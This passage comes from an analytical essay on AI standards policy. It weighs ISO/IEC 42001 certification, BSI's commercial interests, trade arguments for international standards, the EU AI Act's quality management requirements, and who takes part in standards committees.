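Mueller and Yoo also want governments to keep the threat of regulation credible, and cite research from 2000 on companies' environmental behaviour that found such threats work. But Steedman asks for as little regulation as possible, and a government that promises this to industry weakens its own threat. The white paper's possible legal duty on regulators was a mild threat to those that ignored the principles, and it weakened in a similar way. By February 2024, as Sanchez-Graells points out, DSIT was calling the principles voluntary and saying it would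 not rush to legislate. It had also set no date for judging whether the voluntary approach had worked.

### Uptake and effect

An estimated 500 or 600 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist worldwide, compared with more than a million for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. ISO 9001 has had much longer to spread, since it dates from 1987 and ISO/IEC 42001 only from the end of 2023. Companies can also follow a standard without paying for a certificate. Still, the *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, listed limited demand among the main gaps in AI certification, along with doubts about whether the coming standards were ready.

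Nobody appears to have published a study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI systems safer or fairer. Such a study would be difficult because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate, so they might have fewer failures than others even if the standard changed nothing.

Research on older voluntary standards gives some idea of what to expect. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

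Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, improved their compliance with government regulations. This is encouraging for Steedman, but these facilities already had binding rules to comply with, so the finding is little evidence of whether a voluntary standard can substitute for law.

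In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. They found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical firms. Responsible Care had no outside enforcement and no penalties for members that fell short at the time, whereas a company can lose an ISO certificate if it fails an audit.

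Together, these studies make it plausible that an audited AI standard would do some good, especially if backed by clear legal duties. They give much less reason to expect it to restrain a company that sees no advantage in joining.

### BSI's commercial interest

BSI has a financial reason to want more certification. In 2025 its income from audits, training and management system certification was more than three times its income from the division that sells standards. In October 2026 it added a set of assurance schemes to its AI services.

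The government's 2026 strategy cites BSI research in which 81% of surveyed businesses said standards gave a sustained boost to productivity. BSI's evidence warrants caution because businesses that have paid to adopt a standard may be inclined to think well of it, and the survey reports their opinion rather than measured productivity.

But BSI's commercial interest doesn't explain Steedman's preference for minimal law. A strict AI law that required independent checks, as the law on medical devices does, could bring BSI more work than a voluntary market would. The main commercial risk to BSI is that the government writes the technical rules and does the checking itself.

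Some safeguards apply to BSI. It has no shareholders, volunteers on its committees agree the standards, and UKAS assesses its certification work. UKAS has based its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. That standard bars a certifier from approving a system it recently helped the client set up, which matters because BSI also sells consulting.

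These rules deal with conflicts of interest in individual audits. They do less about BSI's interest in a bigger certification market, which it helps shape. BSI and UKAS are founding members of the government-backed consortium on AI assurance, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. Certifiers also depend on fees from the companies they audit, and a company that finds one certifier too strict can look for another.

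## Whether international standards help trade, and who decides what they say

Steedman also argues that standards help British companies sell abroad. He made this case to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee at the June 2025 hearing, where he was discussing standards in general rather than AI.

### The trade argument

If two countries test the same product differently, a company that wants to sell in both has to pay for both tests and sometimes make two versions. With a common standard, it can make one version and test it once. Steedman called international standards "the one common currency". He recalled a Chinese minister asking over dinner why he would want his industries to work to more than one standard.

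Steedman also thinks standards can spread faster than laws, because many countries can adopt one text without changing 120 sets of regulations. An official from the United Arab Emirates told him that 93% of the country's standards were already international. European countries, he said, had moved to identical standards wherever they had a common need, though this took 30 years. But adopting a standard doesn't change the law, so a country could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and still ban an AI product.

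Steedman gave the committee no estimate of how much trade common standards create. Baroness Northover, a former minister for Africa, doubted that Britain got much of the benefit. As a trade envoy there, she had seen Chinese companies bring in British experts to raise their standards. British consultants earned a little from this, she said, while the "huge value" went to China.

Steedman replied that China, like Britain, the United States and Korea, was trying to influence international standards, and that Britain should want to keep China in the system. This doesn't answer her question about who gains. A common standard opens a market to every company that can meet it, including those that charge less, so a British firm that used to win contracts on quality may now face a cheaper rival with the same certificate.

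### China and the European system

Steedman argues for keeping China inside the international system because fragmentation would be "very difficult and costly" for Britain. If China built a separate system and its trading partners adopted it, British exporters would need to meet two sets of standards. This is a good argument for common technical tests, but a weaker one for standards that touch on surveillance or free expression, where governments that disagree may only be able to settle on a vague text.

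Chinese companies already have a prominent place in AI standards. An executive from Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) notes that some people consider China's conduct in standards bodies too aggressive, while others think this concern is an overreaction. The EU responded by giving its member states' standards bodies more power over European standards.

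That response also affects Britain. After Brexit, BSI negotiated to stay in the 34-country European standards system. Steedman told the Lords that British involvement had not fallen, apart from "some bits around the edges". British experts still sit on European committees and run some of them, including the one for the Eurocodes, the rules for designing buildings and other structures.

The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the voting rights of non-EU members as "slightly modified". Under a 2022 EU regulation, only national bodies from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area make the final decision on standards that the European Commission has requested. British experts can help draft the standards for the AI Act, which gives Britain more influence over them than it had over the Act itself, but BSI has no say in the final decision to adopt them.

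### What the trade rules require

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. A government may depart from those standards if they would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or preventing deception.

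Suppose a country requires a safety test for AI in medical scanners. If it uses the international test, then under the agreement the rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another country can try to prove otherwise. If it writes its own test instead, an exporting country can complain, and the government may have to explain why the international one wasn't good enough.

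These obligations fall on governments, and they don't entitle a company to sell a product just because it has a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), say that the exceptions are broad and that standards diverge in practice. The agreement also covers products but not services. It clearly applies to a scanner, but lawyers could argue over whether it applies to software that employers rent online.

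### One product in three markets

The table's example is a hypothetical British company that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sells CV-screening software in the UK, the EU and the United States.

| Market | Cost that the shared standard may remove | Legal duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Separate audits for each large customer | Equality and data protection law |
| EU | Some of the work of documenting risks, roles and internal audits | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, once they apply, plus discrimination and data protection law |
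| United States | A separate management audit for customers who recognise the certificate | Federal discrimination law and any state or city rules on hiring software |

The company saves on paperwork and audits, but it still needs legal advice in each market and may need different tests. Americans often look for hiring discrimination with the "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. If the software shortlists 50% of men and 41% of women, the ratio is 82% and the software passes.

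British law has no such pass mark, so a rejected woman might still win a claim. An expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that deploying a standard that followed the rule would be illegal in the UK. An international committee could agree on how to calculate the ratio, which would save the company some testing, but it would struggle to agree on a ratio that satisfied the law everywhere.

The company's certificate is also less useful in the EU than it might expect. Article 17 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and ruled it unsuitable.

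The main problem was the meaning of "risk". The Commission explained to Corporate Europe Observatory that in ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation. The Act, however, is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the screening software wrongly rejects applicants who never complain, the risk to the company may be small even though the risk to the applicants is not. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, the European AI committee, added that the standard covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act covers products.

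According to the Observatory, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001, and the dispute delayed work on the European quality management standard by more than a year. In this case, having an international standard available seems to have slowed Europe down.

Europe has adopted other international texts more easily. For example, CEN and CENELEC adopted an ISO and IEC specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, according to *Standardised bias?*, an article on Europe's standards bodies. The Observatory reported that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC ones. Steedman's trade argument therefore holds for part of the work on AI. The remaining differences may be hardest on small companies, which can least afford separate advice for each country. A WTO report on AI and trade similarly warned about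 fragmented regulation, according to the business news site Zawya.

### The telecoms warning

Steedman wants more British people to help write international standards, because how well the standards serve Britain depends on what they contain. He told the Lords that about 14,000 people in the UK took part and that the country probably needed 20,000. BSI counted fewer committee members at the end of that year. Steedman saw "no barrier at all" to entrepreneurs joining, but acknowledged complaints about the cost of travelling to meetings. He also said that some countries send many experts because controlling a standard helps their own industries.

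He gave telecoms as an example of what can go wrong. About 20 years ago, he said, governments in Britain, the United States and elsewhere lost interest in telecoms standards and left them to industry. He thought that industry without good governance of the process "will inevitably create trouble", particularly over intellectual property. For instance, a company that gets its patented technology into a standard may be able to charge every rival that has to follow the standard.

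Steedman proposed that government coordinate Britain's contribution and that more people take part. He cited quantum technology, where Britain won the right to run the secretariat of a new international committee even though the United States, China and Korea also wanted it. But more British participants won't necessarily make a committee more balanced. If the extra 6,000 people all worked for technology companies, consumers would have no more influence than before, even though Britain would have more.

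### Fairness in a technical committee

Critics of AI standards worry that committees will settle questions about people's rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI, accepts that industry-led committees work well for something like a child's car seat, because people broadly agree on what makes a seat safe and how to test it. But AI standards often combine a measurement with a value judgement. The EU, for example, has asked for standards on whether a dataset is "representative".

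For CV-screening software, the data could represent a company's current staff, everyone who applies, or everyone who could do the job. A statistician can measure how well the data matches each group but can't say which group it should match. If most of the current staff are men, the choice could decide who gets an interview. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the same institute, Galvagna (2023) concluded that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

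Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They chose people with different roles, partly because people who write standards have an interest in there being more of them. The experts included members of the traditional standards bodies, people from rival organisations such as business consortia, and users of standards in government and companies. The sample is good for finding a range of problems, but it can't show how common each opinion is.

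The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer, but many doubted that standards bodies were equipped to deal with fairness. One said that these bodies had mostly worked on measurements and device safety and had little experience of social questions. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an existing report on bias, treats bias as a kind of accuracy problem and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

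Language models make this harder. When software sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject", an auditor can compare the rates for different groups. A chatbot might write a job advert, summarise a CV and advise someone on whether to apply, and it could be unfair at each task without producing a simple rate. Much of the existing work on standards assumes systems that sort. Companies also build other products on the same language model, so a bias in the model can spread to all of them.

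Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should focus on management practices and well-understood problems, and work with faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes, on detailed tests. This divides the technical work sensibly, but it doesn't settle who should make the value judgements, since a safety institute's engineers have no special authority to decide what is fair either.

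### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC don't publish lists of their AI experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who appeared to be members of JTC 21. It also examined the membership of some national AI committees.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (Europe) | 143 | 55%, including consultants | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
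| BSI's AI committee (UK) | 89 | Over half | About 20% | 2 people |
| AFNOR's AI committee (France) | Not given | Over half | 18% | 4% |

The European count is incomplete, since the European Commission put the membership at more than 200. The Commission also cites a March 2025 survey with a different result, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and some "independents" may be people whom the Observatory would call consultants. Neither source shows conclusively whether industry has a majority in Europe. The British figures are harder to dismiss, since two people out of 89 is very few even if the list left some members out.

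Headcounts may also understate the influence of large companies. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Multinationals can also place staff on several national committees. One expert told the Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions at a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager.

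Not every AI company seems to be trying to control the committees. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI, for example, was largely absent. They also heard praise for the number of countries involved in SC 42, which had 45 participating members and 25 observers. But members from poorer countries often abstained from votes.

### Consumer representatives and public comment

Defenders of the system point out that outsiders can take part in several ways. The EU helps fund four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in standards work. The consumer body, ANEC, gets an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. The small-business body leads the group responsible for the European standards on risk and quality management.

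Members of the public can comment on European drafts, as they can on ISO ones, even if they don't belong to their national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates. People in Britain can comment too. The Commission also argues that standards need industry's expertise, and that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

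These are real safeguards, and the dispute over the meaning of "risk" suggests that the European process can correct an international text. But the four organisations have no vote on the standards and no automatic place at ISO and IEC. That is a particular problem for Britain, because its government has pointed regulators mainly towards international standards.

Outsiders also struggle to check who has influenced a text. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each JTC 21 expert, not whom the expert works for. The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and said that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them, but she urged it to press the standards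 bodies to be more open.

Wider participation can slow agreement. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers sometimes reopened questions on which a committee had nearly agreed. *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the European standards bodies suspended their usual consensus process and asked selected experts to finish the delayed standards for the AI Act. Many of the specialists involved objected strongly. This episode undercuts the broad agreement on which Steedman's case rests.

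Another option is for public authorities to write the most contested parts. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by academics that the Commission issue its own specifications after open public deliberation. The AI Act allows the Commission to write such specifications, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so at that stage.
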